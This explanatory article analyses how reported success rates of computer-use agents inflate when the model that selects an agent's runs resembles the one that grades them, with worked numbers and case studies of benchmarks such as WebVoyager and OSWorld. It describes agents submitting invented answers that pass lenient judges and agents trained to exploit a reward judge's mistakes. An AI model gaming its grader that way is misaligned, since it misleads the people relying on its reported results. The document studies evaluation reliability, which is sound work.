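# Score inflation when computer-use agents check their own work and a similar judge grades it

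## How computer-use agents check their own work and how their runs are graded

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. It receives an instruction in ordinary words and a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, receives the next screenshot, and repeats this until it declares the task finished or reaches its step limit. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded. A run is the full record of one attempt's actions, screenshots and final answer.

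Many agent systems also use a language model, the selecting judge, to check attempts. Based on its verdict, the system stops, tries again or picks among several attempts. Some benchmarks also use a language model, the grading judge, to decide whether the submitted run counts towards the score.

Scores become inflated when the judge that selects an agent's runs and the judge that grades them are the same model or similar ones. The system retries runs that the selecting judge recognizes as failures, but submits failed runs that the judge mistakes for successes. Retrying and selecting therefore find more real successes, but also accumulate failures that look like successes. A grader with unrelated blind spots would catch many of these failures, but one with the same blind spots as the selecting judge passes them, so the reported score rises by more than real success does. Score inflation is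 the reported success rate minus the true success rate of the submitted runs, and no one can calculate it from the reported score alone.

### One task from instruction to answer

One task in *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) asks the agent to find the Smart Folio, an iPad cover, on Apple's website and report the closest pickup point to zip code 90038. WebVoyager is the name of both the agent and the benchmark. The agent works in a real browser on the live web. At each step, the model receives a screenshot on which a script has drawn numbered boxes around most of the buttons, links and text fields. The model writes a short thought and then one action in a fixed format: click on a numbered element, type into one, scroll, wait, go back, or jump to Google. The prompt keeps all earlier thoughts and actions but only the three latest page observations, because old pages tend to confuse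 the model. The run ends when the model issues an "ANSWER" action or reaches 15 steps. On this task, the agent answered "Apple Tower Theatre", a store in Los Angeles.

Nothing in that loop tests the answer. The model that did the work also decides when it is done, and it can be wrong. One agent was asked how many teams play in the Scottish Premiership and when Hibernian's latest match began. It gave the number of teams, said that finding the kick-off time would take more browsing, and stopped. Any competent judge would reject that run, but He et al. also describe a subtler failure, in which an agent looking for the cheapest product names a cheap one on the screen without sorting by price.

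The Smart Folio task could go wrong in the same way. The agent might open the right product page, see a store name that the site displays by default, and report it without entering the zip code. The last screenshot would show the right product, a pickup notice and a store. Some judges would be more likely than others to catch this mistake.

### Three uses of self-checking

Checking takes the least computation when it happens as the agent is about to submit its answer. The system holds back the answer and sends it to the selecting judge with the task and some or all of the screenshots. If the judge passes the answer, the system submits it. If not, the agent resumes where it left off, with whatever steps remain. Surfer-H, a web agent from the French company H Company, uses a separate validator model for this check. Other agents check their own work without a separate judge. *An Illusion of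 Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Operator reviewed the task's requirements in the middle of a run and corrected filters it had missed. Such checking is still rare on long tasks, where leading agents use less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors, according to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026).

A retry loop repeats whole runs. If the selecting judge rejects a finished run, it writes down why, and the system restarts the task with that criticism in the agent's prompt. This continues until the judge accepts a run or the allowed attempts run out. In the Smart Folio case, the agent could use a note that nobody entered the zip code to correct its next attempt. Wrongly accepting a bad run does much more harm than wrongly rejecting a good one, because it ends the loop and makes the failure the submission. After a wrong rejection, the agent has used up an attempt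 but may well succeed again.

In best-of-N selection, the system makes N runs of the same task without feedback, often in parallel. The selecting judge scores the runs or compares them with each other, and the system submits the one the judge ranks highest. A comparison always has a winner, so the system may submit a run even when all N failed, and that run will tend to be the failure that looks most like a success.

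### Scripts that inspect the final state

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) grades agents with scripts instead of language models. Each of its 369 desktop tasks has its own checking script and runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the benchmark can restore to a saved state. When the agent stops, the software may first save an open file or reopen an application. It then copies out the evidence it needs, such as the finished spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and an evaluation function compares this with the goal and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the function checks whether any Amazon cookies remain. The steps the agent took and the confidence of its closing message don't affect the score. The exception is a small group of impossible tasks, on which the agent scores by issuing a "FAIL" action.

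*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) does the same for phones, with 116 tasks in 20 apps. When a task is to text a given message to a given number, the script searches the phone's message database for that message and number. The score for a two-part task, such as creating a note and then texting its contents to someone, is the average of two checks. The software also fills in names, numbers and dates at random each time, so an agent cannot pass by repeating a memorized sequence of actions.

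Scripts also grade some runs incorrectly. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the tasks in OSWorld and found serious errors in about 10% of them. In one task, the instruction says that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The script checks only that the zoom level went down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% still passes. The script for a car rental task is too strict, because it requires a noon pickup that the instruction never mentions. These faults distort the score, but they have little to do with what makes a screenshot look convincing to a language model, so even a flawed script is a useful check on a selecting judge.

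### People and language models as graders

Runs on live websites are harder to grade with a script, because the pages keep changing and outsiders can't inspect servers such as Apple's. He et al. therefore used human review as their main measure. Reviewers saw every screenshot and action in a run and gave a yes-or-no verdict, and on a subset of 300 tasks three people judged each run. For their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, Xue et al. had at least two people review each run and a third settle disagreements.

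Human review is slow, so both teams also built a language-model judge. The WebVoyager judge receives the task, the agent's final answer and either all the screenshots or the most recent ones, but not the list of actions. WebVoyager instructs the judge to trust the screenshots where they contradict the answer, but to "choose to believe the content" where the answer contains something that no screenshot shows. An agent that invents a store name can therefore pass if no screenshot contradicts it. Xue and colleagues found that invented content in final answers was a main cause of this judge's wrong passes.

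Their replacement, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists the key points that a success must satisfy. For the Smart Folio these might be the right product and a pickup search near 90038.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5, and keeps those at or above a threshold.
3. It receives the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns success or failure.

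WebJudge never receives the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues left it out partly because some agents do not produce one and partly because final answers can contain invented content. OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains the benchmark, also requires submitters to keep the agent's own statements out of the action list, since these cause many false passes.

Each design has a different weakness. WebJudge has a fair chance of catching the error in the imaginary Smart Folio run, because its list of actions doesn't show the agent typing a zip code. The WebVoyager judge would have to notice from the screenshots that the zip code was missing. But if an agent does everything correctly on screen and then reports the wrong store, WebJudge cannot catch the error, because it doesn't have the agent's answer to compare with the page.

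*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, a judge that uses all of this evidence. It writes its success criteria from the task alone, before any model processes the run, and then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.

| Grader | Screenshots | List of actions | Final answer | State of the machine |
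| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld script | No | No | No, apart from "FAIL" | Yes |
| Human reviewers of WebVoyager | All | Yes | Yes | No |
| WebVoyager judge | All, or the most recent | No | Yes | No |
| WebJudge | Those it rates relevant | Yes | No | No |
| Universal Verifier | Most relevant for each criterion | Yes | Yes | No |

### Which versions are in use in late 2026

The 2024 versions of these benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest. The best model in the original OSWorld paper completed 12.24% of the tasks. In July 2025 the benchmark's makers released a repaired edition. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months on some 300 reported problems, including changed websites, ambiguous instructions and overly strict scripts. The team fixed faulty tasks mainly by altering their checking scripts, to change the tasks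 themselves as little as possible. Agents are now close to the maximum score on that edition too. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official table from August 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading system at 90.2%. The table's "Multi-rollout" column is the first place to check whether an entry used several runs per task.

OSWorld 2.0 followed in June 2026. It has 108 long tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and it scores each against about 27 checkpoints. It now uses model judges for matters such as whether an email suits its context. Their decisions account for 11.53% of the total partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint, and at most half of the partial score on any one task. The benchmark also has a binary score, which Epoch AI explains requires every checkpoint of a task to pass. A single model-graded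 checkpoint can therefore decide the whole task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has a partial score of 66.9% and a binary score of 32.0%, according to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev.

AndroidWorld has changed the least. *MAPLE* (2026), a November paper on a phone agent, still uses its 116 tasks, though it lists 13 with design or scoring problems. For web agents, WebVoyager is still used as a secondary benchmark, and Online-Mind2Web has become the stricter test. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 websites, and its maintainers updated 36 of them in November 2025, according to the *Online-Mind2Web* dataset page. It has separate leaderboards for WebJudge and for human review. Operator led the human evaluation in 2025 with 61.3%. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, a page by the company that now carries out the reviews, lists the top agent at 97.67%. When scores are that close to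 100%, a few points of grading error are as large as the differences between the leading agents.

### Error rates and pass@k

Suppose that a judge grades 100 runs, of which 40 truly succeeded and 60 truly failed.

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | All runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| All runs | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of truly successful runs that the judge passes, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of truly failed runs that the judge passes, here 12 out of 60, or 20%. The reported success rate is 48% and the true rate is 40%, so the score inflation is 8 percentage points.

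The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passed, which is 20% here. It is easily confused with the share of passed runs that were failures, which is 12 of 48, or 25%. The latter is the complement of precision, the share of passed runs that truly succeeded. Papers on these judges sometimes report the false positive rate and sometimes precision. They also often report agreement, the share of all runs on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. Agreement here is 84%, close to the developers' own figures for WebJudge and the WebVoyager judge, even with a false positive rate of 20%. Rosset and colleagues measured higher false positive rates for both judges, at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for the WebVoyager judge.

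A judge can also report the correct success rate while misjudging many individual runs. If this judge had passed only 28 of the 40 successful runs, it would have reported exactly 40%, because the 12 successes it wrongly failed would have offset the 12 failures it wrongly passed. A retry loop that relied on this judge could still stop at one of those wrong passes.

Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs passes the grader. With k = 1, it is the ordinary success rate. If one of four Smart Folio runs passes, the task counts in full towards pass@4, although an agent that submitted one of the four at random would pass only a quarter of the time. So pass@k measures how often there was a passing run to choose, not whether the agent could have recognized it. The grader's errors also affect pass@k, and every extra run is another chance for a false positive. If the judge that selects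 among N runs gives exactly the grader's verdicts, best-of-N selection picks a passing run whenever there is one, and the reported score equals pass@N.

### How much the two judges can overlap

- Same model, same prompt. Given the same evidence, the grader repeats the selecting judge's work. Only randomness in the model's output can separate them, and there is little of it: when Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times, the agents' success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.
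- Same model, another prompt. Errors that come from the instructions, such as believing whatever the answer contains, may disappear. Errors of perception, such as misreading a small date on a calendar, probably stay.
- Same provider, different model. The two probably have much of their training data and methods in common. How far this carries over to their mistakes is a matter for measurement.
- Different provider. This is better on its face, but it is not the same as independence.
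- No model at all. A script tests the machine's final state, or people review the run without knowing the selecting judge's verdict.

This is the expected order, but it can change depending on the evidence each judge receives. Two models from rival companies may well fail together if both read an invented answer and are told to believe it. A single model used in two set-ups might fail in both less often than that if it sees the final answer in one and the list of actions in the other.

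The score also depends on which model drives the agent. He and colleagues ran the agent with GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o in turn, then had each model judge all the runs. Each model scored its own runs highest. GPT-4o's margin was about one percentage point, which could be noise. Claude 3 Opus gave its own runs 61.6% and the others about 55%, while both OpenAI models ranked Claude's runs last. Xue and colleagues argue that this bias is weaker in WebJudge, which looks mainly at screenshots of websites rather than text that a model wrote. This is plausible, but reducing a judge's preference for its own text would not help when two judges misread the same screenshot.

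Xue and colleagues also recommend using WebJudge inside the agent, to provide feedback for another attempt and to filter out bad runs. A developer who does this and then reports a WebJudge score may be using the same model and prompt both to check the agent's work and to grade it.

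## Finding out which model selects and which model grades

Few headline scores come with the names of both judges, though a careful reader can often find them. The selecting judge usually appears in the description of the agent, under a name such as validator, verifier or critic. The grading judge appears in the evaluation set-up or an appendix. Five questions cover most of what a reader needs:

1. Which model accepts or rejects attempts, and does it do so in the finished agent, in training or in both?
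2. How many attempts can the agent make, and what does it carry over from one to the next?
3. What does the system submit if the selecting judge accepts nothing? It could be the last answer, or no answer at all, which counts as a failure.
4. Which model grades, with which prompt, and do people correct any of its verdicts?
5. What evidence does each judge receive?

Retries after website or browser problems don't favor convincing failures, because they don't depend on a judge's opinion of the answer. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the WebVoyager benchmark, allows retries after website outages, rate limits and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that block automated visitors), but not after mistakes in the agent's own reasoning or navigation. *MolmoWeb* (2026), a report on an openly released web agent, allows up to ten retries per run for errors in the browser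 environment.

The label "pass@1" can mislead here. It means one run per task, but a selecting judge may still reject several answers within that run.

Human correction can also bias a score if it covers only some of the verdicts. Akkil and colleagues audited eleven published WebVoyager results and found that the developers of Browser Use, a web agent, had people review only the runs that the automatic evaluator had marked as "failure" or "unknown". That review could correct wrongly rejected runs but not wrongly accepted ones. The audit lists the grading method for OpenAI's Operator as unknown, and it has no column for the selecting judge or the number of attempts.

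The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of agent. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard has both human and WebJudge scores for four agents, as reported by the web-agent company Yutori:

| Agent | Human reviewers | WebJudge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigator (Yutori's own) | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

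WebJudge was stricter than people on three agents and more lenient on Claude 4.5, which moved from fourth place to second under its grading. Subtracting a fixed number of points from model-graded scores therefore wouldn't correct them.

### Surfer-H: GPT-4o in both roles

H Company published enough about Surfer-H, its web agent from June 2025, to answer most of the five questions. Andreux, Baldas Skuk and colleagues (2025) describe the agent's three modules in *Surfer-H Meets Holo1*. A policy model chooses the actions, a localizer finds the screen coordinates of the element to click, and a validator checks the answer. Holo1, the company's own family of small models, can fill any of these roles. The best-scoring configuration uses Holo1-7B as the policy and the localizer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the validator.

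The validator receives the task, the answer and the last few screenshots. If it rejects the answer, the agent adds the validator's explanation to its notes and keeps browsing, for up to ten attempts in all. If the agent reaches 30 steps without an answer, the system forces it to give one. The paper describes this limit once as per attempt and once as per task, so the maximum for a task could be 300 steps or 30.

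The grade is the majority vote of three GPT-4o samples, so the same model selects and grades. The paper doesn't give the grading prompt or the number of screenshots the grader receives, so the fifth question is only half answered.

Taking a majority of three votes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose GPT-4o would pass a particular failed run nine times out of ten. The chance that at least two of three independent samples pass it is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. Voting reduces occasional errors, but it slightly increases the errors the model usually makes, which a GPT-4o validator has probably made already.

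These are the WebVoyager scores with Holo1-7B as the policy and two different validators:

| Attempts allowed | GPT-4o validates | Holo1-7B validates | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69.6% | 55.4% | 14.2 |
| 2 | 80.8% | 66.3% | 14.5 |
| 5 | 88.2% | 75.7% | 12.5 |
| 10 | 92.2% | 80.4% | 11.8 |

Other publications quote different scores from this table. Steel.dev ranks Surfer-H fifth on WebVoyager at 92.2% and mentions the ten attempts and the GPT-4o validator in a note. *MolmoWeb* and *OpenWebRL* (2026), a paper on training small web agents, both list Holo1-7B at 55.4%, which matches the score for one attempt with Holo1-7B as its own validator. The two scores are about 37 points apart, although the policy model is the same.

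The number of attempts also affects how Surfer-H compares with rivals. It overtakes Google's Project Mariner, which scored 83.5%, only when it has five attempts. Three people graded each of Mariner's tasks, according to the audit by Akkil and colleagues. Andreux and colleagues warn that the rival scores come from different dates, slightly different websites and different evaluation methods.

### Does the gap between validators measure inflation?

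The right-hand column of that table could reflect score inflation, because GPT-4o grades both configurations and should share more blind spots with a GPT-4o validator than with Holo1-7B. If so, about 12 points of the 92.2% would be false.

The numbers don't support this. The gap is already 14 points at one attempt, before any retry. If it came from retries, it should start near zero and widen as the system makes more of them. From one attempt to ten, the score rises by 22.6 points with GPT-4o as validator and by 25.0 points with Holo1-7B, so the gap narrows. With the smaller Holo1-3B, the gap widens from 12.2 to 16.5 points. Because the two model sizes show opposite trends, they are poor evidence that retries have any steady effect.

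The gap at one attempt is odd. If the system submits its only answer whatever the validator decides, the choice of validator cannot affect the score, and the two columns should differ only by chance. With 643 tasks, the standard error of the difference is only about 2.7 points. Perhaps a rejected answer counts as a failure. The one-attempt score would then be the share of answers that the validator accepts and the grader passes, so a validator that rejects many good answers would lower it. The paper describes the limit as the number of attempts before the agent "must respond", which suggests that the agent submits its last answer even if the validator rejects it, but this wording does not settle the matter, so the third question belongs on the list.

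If rejected answers do count as failures, shared errors could still explain part of the gap. As validator, GPT-4o might accept a bad answer that Holo1-7B would have rejected, and then pass it as grader. So the one-attempt figures rule out retries as the source of the initial gap, but not every effect of using one model as both validator and grader.

Andreux and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which is that validation is harder than choosing actions or finding buttons, or that it takes a larger model. Consistent with this, the loss at ten attempts is smaller with the 7B model (about 12 points) than with the 3B model (about 16). A weak validator stops at more failures and wastes more attempts, which would lower real success as well as the reported score.

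Holo1 isn't a clean comparison either. H Company trained it on more than a million validation examples whose verdicts and explanations came from larger "frontier" models, which the paper doesn't name. If GPT-4o was one of them, Holo1 may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes, and the table would be comparing GPT-4o with a weaker model trained partly to imitate it.

Blind human verdicts on the submitted answers, for both validators at one attempt and at ten, would separate these explanations. If inflation is the main cause, people should reject a larger share of the answers the grader passed when GPT-4o validates than when Holo1-7B does, and the difference should grow with the number of attempts. If Holo1-7B is a weak validator, people should reject about the same share of passes in both configurations but find fewer real successes among the answers Holo1-7B accepted. The validator's verdict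 on each answer would also help, by showing how often the grader would have passed an answer the validator rejected.

The size of the rise is also a poor guide to how much the judges overlap. Andreux and colleagues tested nine policy models with GPT-4o as both validator and grader. Scores rose by 16.1 to 33.5 points between one attempt and ten, and the two policies that started lowest rose the most. The smallest rise, from 68.2% to 84.3%, came when GPT-4o was also the policy, which was the configuration with the most overlap. GPT-4o may have had less room to improve, or it may have repeated the same mistakes on every attempt.

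### Surfer 2: different graders on different benchmarks

H Company's next agent came out in October 2025. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025), in *Surfer 2*, name the selecting judge for each benchmark in one table and describe the graders in an appendix. Put together, they look like this:

| Benchmark | Selecting judge | Grader | pass@1 | Best reported pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager | GPT-4.1 | Three GPT-4o calls | 97.1% | 100% (k = 10) |
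| WebArena | o3 | Web page checks and five GPT-4.1 calls | 69.6% | 84.9% (k = 10) |
| OSWorld | o3 | Scripts | 60.1% | 77.0% (k = 10) |
| AndroidWorld | o3 | Scripts | 87.1% | 93.1% (k = 3) |

WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites, such as a shop and a forum. All the judges in the table are OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 selects on WebVoyager and helps grade on WebArena, so readers need to know a judge's role as well as its name.

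On WebVoyager, the selecting judge is GPT-4.1 and the grader is GPT-4o, a different model from the same provider. GPT-4.1 receives the task, the agent's reasoning, its actions, the proposed answer and the most recent screenshots. GPT-4o works from the last five screenshots with the original WebVoyager prompt, so it has no list of actions. The selecting judge has probably already received most of what the grader receives. The grader would miss an early error that left no trace in the last five screenshots, and both judges could accept an invented answer.

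The selecting judge is part of every run, including those that produced the pass@1 scores. Andreux and colleagues report that validation at several stages catches 15–20% of errors before they spread. They don't report how many wrong answers the judge accepts, which matters more for score inflation.

The Surfer 2 report also estimates that model-based evaluation has an error rate of 5–10%. It doesn't give the basis for this figure or say which benchmarks it covers, but we can apply it to the report's own WebVoyager score of 97.1%. That score comes from a selection of 590 tasks, so the grader passed about 573 runs and rejected 17. An error rate of 10% would mean 59 wrong verdicts. At most 17 of those could be wrong rejections, so at least 42 would have to be wrong passes. The true success rate would then be between 87.1% and 92.9%, or 4 to 10 points below the reported score. With an error rate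 of 5%, the range is roughly 92% to 98%, so the reported score could be right.

Even 10% may be too low for harder tasks. *WebRetriever* (2026), a newer web benchmark, tested the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o on runs from five agents. On average, the judge agreed with people on only 65.2% of the runs. The tasks are different, so that figure doesn't carry over to Surfer 2 either, but it shows that a judge that is accurate on one set of tasks may not be accurate on another.

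The 100% is a pass@10 score, so no judge had to select the passing runs, and the grader's false positives count towards it. Andreux and colleagues describe the benchmark as effectively saturated, which is true of the score, but checking whether the agent completed all 590 tasks would require an independent grader.

On OSWorld, o3 decides when to accept an answer, and scripts check the result. Fooling o3 doesn't make a failed run more likely to pass a script, so the rise from 60.1% to 77.0% is much better evidence that extra runs find real successes. But 77.0% is a pass@10 score, so it doesn't measure how well a system does when it has to choose one run.

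H Company's public announcement, *Surfer 2* (2025), shows why the number of attempts should be reported with the score. One of its highlights is that the agent surpasses human performance on the desktop. With one run, the agent scores 60.1% on OSWorld, below the human baseline of 72.4%. It passes that baseline only at pass@10, as the announcement explains further down.

Could the difference between WebVoyager and OSWorld measure the inflation from model grading? The contrast looks striking: ten runs recovered all the remaining failures under the model grader, but only 42% of them under the scripts (16.9 of 39.9 points). Too many other things differ, however:

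- WebVoyager mostly asks for information from live websites, while OSWorld asks for changes to documents, images and settings.
- The WebVoyager tasks came from a curated subset, because changes to live websites can make tasks obsolete. OSWorld still contains some tasks with faulty scripts, and an overly strict script can fail a correct run ten times out of ten.
- The agent itself was different. On WebVoyager, a second model planned the work and delegated it, and on OSWorld there was no such planner.
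- GPT-4.1 was the selecting judge on WebVoyager, and o3 on OSWorld.

Any of these could produce a large difference without any grading errors. Having people regrade the WebVoyager runs would be more informative, because the agent, the tasks and the selecting judge would stay the same.

### Three set-ups from 2026

Developers still use GPT-4o, an old model by now, to grade WebVoyager. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (September 2026) reports a score of 93.4% from a GPT-4o judge. If an agent's retry loop used GPT-4o to select attempts, the same model would therefore still grade the agent in a current benchmark table.

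The clearest case of complete overlap is *MolmoWeb*. Its main results come from single runs, but it also tests best-of-N selection, in which the benchmark's own judge picks the best run and then grades it. With up to 100 steps per run, using four runs instead of one raises the 8B model's score from 78.2% to 94.7% on WebVoyager and from 35.3% to 60.5% on Online-Mind2Web. Because the same verdicts both select and grade the runs, these are necessarily pass@4 scores. *MolmoWeb* treats the increases as evidence of what parallel runs can gain. Some of the gain is surely real, since four runs give an agent more chances to succeed, but this design cannot detect a failed run that the judge wrongly passed.

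*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for long computer tasks that can finish only after a verifier approves its progress. On OSWorld-Verified, scripts grade the results. On the web benchmark Mind2Web, the open model Qwen3.5-27B grades them using a prompt in the style of WebJudge. The same model also drives one of the two versions of the agent.

In a separate test on OSWorld tasks, Qwen3.5-27B also had to choose the best of up to five finished runs without access to the script's score. This improved results only when the judge received detailed evidence, such as cell values and the state of web pages. With poorer evidence, selection was "harmful or near-random". The *MolmoWeb* design could not have shown this, because a judge that grades its own choices always appears to choose well.

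In the third set-up, selection happens during training. Wuying-Browser-Agent-27B, from Alibaba Cloud, scores 80.6% on WebVoyager with one run per task. Steel.dev notes that judges from the same model family supplied the training rewards and graded the benchmark.

| System and benchmark | Who selects | Who grades | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MolmoWeb*, WebVoyager | GPT-4o, among finished runs | GPT-4o, same verdicts | Complete |
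| *MolmoWeb*, Online-Mind2Web | o4-mini, among finished runs | o4-mini, same verdicts | Complete |
| StructAgent, OSWorld-Verified (best of five) | Qwen3.5-27B | Scripts | None by design |
| Wuying-Browser-Agent-27B, WebVoyager | A model judge, through training rewards | A judge from the same family | Through training |

Overlap through training is easy to miss because the finished agent may have no selecting judge. But an agent trained with rewards from a judge has had thousands of chances to learn what that judge accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. Alibaba reports 96.4% agreement between Wuying's judge and people on 500 runs, which offers some reassurance about that judge.

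*OpenWebRL* describes this kind of training in more detail. GPT-4.1 first decided which example runs counted as successes, then supplied the rewards for further training, which took about 43,200 calls per training run. The team also trained an 8B judge to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts. When this judge supplied the rewards instead, the 4B agent's average over three benchmarks hardly changed, from 68.4% to 68.3%, though its WebVoyager score fell from 74.1% to 68.9%. The 8B judge is cheaper, but because it imitates GPT-4.1, these results are weak evidence about the effect of using an independent judge.

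A grader's accuracy figures need the same care as the scores. Wu and colleagues checked their Mind2Web grader against human labels on 150 examples. It agreed with people on 129, wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14. Their table gives the false positives as 4.7%, which is 7 out of all 150 examples. The false positive rate must be higher, because it counts only the runs that truly failed. If half of the examples were failures, which is close to their agents' failure rate, it would be 7 out of 75, or about 9%. Runs that the agent's own verifier had already approved would be a harder test, because the failures among them have already passed one model's check.

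## Calculating how much a shared judge can inflate the score

A first estimate needs three numbers: the probability p that an attempt truly succeeds, the selecting judge's true positive rate s1, and its false positive rate s0. This estimate assumes that every task is equally hard and that every attempt and verdict is drawn independently. Both assumptions fail for real agents, sometimes badly, but the simple case shows where the inflation comes from.

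### True success after retries

The selecting judge accepts a run either because the run succeeded and the judge recognized this, or because the run failed and fooled the judge. The chance that it accepts any one attempt is

a = p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0

and the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded is

c = p·s1 / a

With K attempts allowed, the judge rejects all of them with probability (1 − a)^K, so the loop ends in an accepted run on 1 − (1 − a)^K of the tasks. If the system submits nothing on the rest, the true success rate is c × [1 − (1 − a)^K].

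*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and shows that it also applies to best-of-N selection when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and the system submits a random run from those that passed. Choosing randomly among the accepted runs is equivalent to shuffling all the runs and taking the first accepted one, which is what a retry loop does.

If p = 0.5, s1 = 0.9 and s0 = 0.3, then a = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 and c = 0.45/0.60 = 75%. With ten attempts per task, the judge rejects all ten on only about one task in 10,000, so true success is practically 75%. Without the loop, the same agent succeeds on 50% of tasks, so the true gain is 25 points.

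More attempts can't push true success above c. Before selection, the odds of success are p to 1 − p, and acceptance multiplies them by s1/s0. Here they go from 1:1 to 3:1. For a given p, the ceiling depends only on this ratio, so a judge that rejects half of all good runs leaves the ceiling unchanged if it also halves its wrong passes, though it needs more attempts. Reaching a ceiling of 95% from p = 0.5 requires a ratio of 19, which at s1 = 0.9 means a false positive rate below 5%.

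Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument about code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Models wrote solutions to short programming tasks, with the ordinary unit tests serving as the selecting judge and a much larger set of tests doing the grading. For several of the weaker models, the estimated accuracy with unlimited attempts was still below GPT-4o's with one. Stroebl and colleagues add that these gaps "would have been invisible" if the ordinary tests had also been the benchmark.

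Many systems submit the last run even when the judge has rejected everything. That adds a term to true success:

(1 − a)^K × p(1 − s1)/(1 − a)

The second factor is the share of rejected runs that were really successes, which is 12.5% in the example. The extra term raises true success from 45% to 50% with one attempt, but it is negligible after ten. Wrongly rejected runs can matter in practice. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an agent with one attempt fixed 32.5% of the issues, and letting a model verifier veto its patches lowered that to 25.1%, as Iyengar calculated from published runs.

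### Two graders with the same error rates

We now add a grading judge with true positive rate g1 = 0.9 and false positive rate g0 = 0.3, the same rates as the selecting judge. On single runs without a loop, its grades give a success rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%, which is 10 points above the true rate of 50%. The score after ten attempts depends on whether the two judges make their mistakes on the same runs.

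If the same judge also grades the runs, and always gives the same verdict on a given run, it passes every run it accepted during selection. The reported score then rises by 40 points, from 60% to 100%, although the true gain is only 25 points.

The 100% contains no information about the agent, because with enough attempts an identical grader gives 100% for any value of p, including zero, as long as s0 is above zero. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrates the same problem with brain scans. The researchers used the same measurements to choose which points in the brain to analyze and to test how well activity at those points revealed which object a person was looking at and which task the person was doing. Accuracy was above 90% for both, even when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they chose the points with separate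 data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the result for the task also disappeared, but accuracy for the objects was still about 75%. Circular selection can therefore exaggerate a real effect or create a false one, and an analyst can't tell which from the circular result alone. Of the 134 brain-imaging papers the researchers checked from five leading journals, 42% had at least one analysis of this kind.

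The result is very different if the grader's errors are independent. The grader then passes 90% of the accepted successes and 30% of the accepted failures, so the score rises from 60% to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%.

That level happens to be right because the grader's two kinds of error cancel out, but the reported gain is 15 points, while the true gain is 25. An independent grader always shrinks the gain like this. When retries turn a failure into a success, the chance that the run passes rises from g0 to g1 rather than from 0 to 1, so the reported gain is the true gain multiplied by g1 − g0, which is 0.6 in this example.

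### Adding error correlation

Most pairs of judges are somewhere between these extremes. The usual measure is φ, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no verdicts. It is 0 when the verdicts are unrelated and 1 when they always match. It has to be calculated separately for failed runs and successful ones, because two competent judges agree on most runs by being right.

On failed runs, the chance that both judges pass is

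s0·g0 + φ·√(s0(1 − s0)·g0(1 − g0))

Dividing by s0 gives the chance that the grader passes a failure that the selecting judge has already accepted:

g0 + φ·√(g0(1 − g0)(1 − s0)/s0)

The formula for accepted successes has the same form:

g1 + φ·√(g1(1 − g1)(1 − s1)/s1)

The two values of φ can differ, but the example uses 0.4 for both. The grader then passes 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58% of the accepted failures, nearly twice its ordinary rate, and 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 94% of the accepted successes. The resulting score is 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.58 = 85%.

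The table follows the example through the loop, for a system that submits its last run if the judge accepts none.

| Attempts allowed | True success | Independent grader | Grader with φ = 0.4 | Identical grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 71.0% | 72.6% | 81.0% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 74.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

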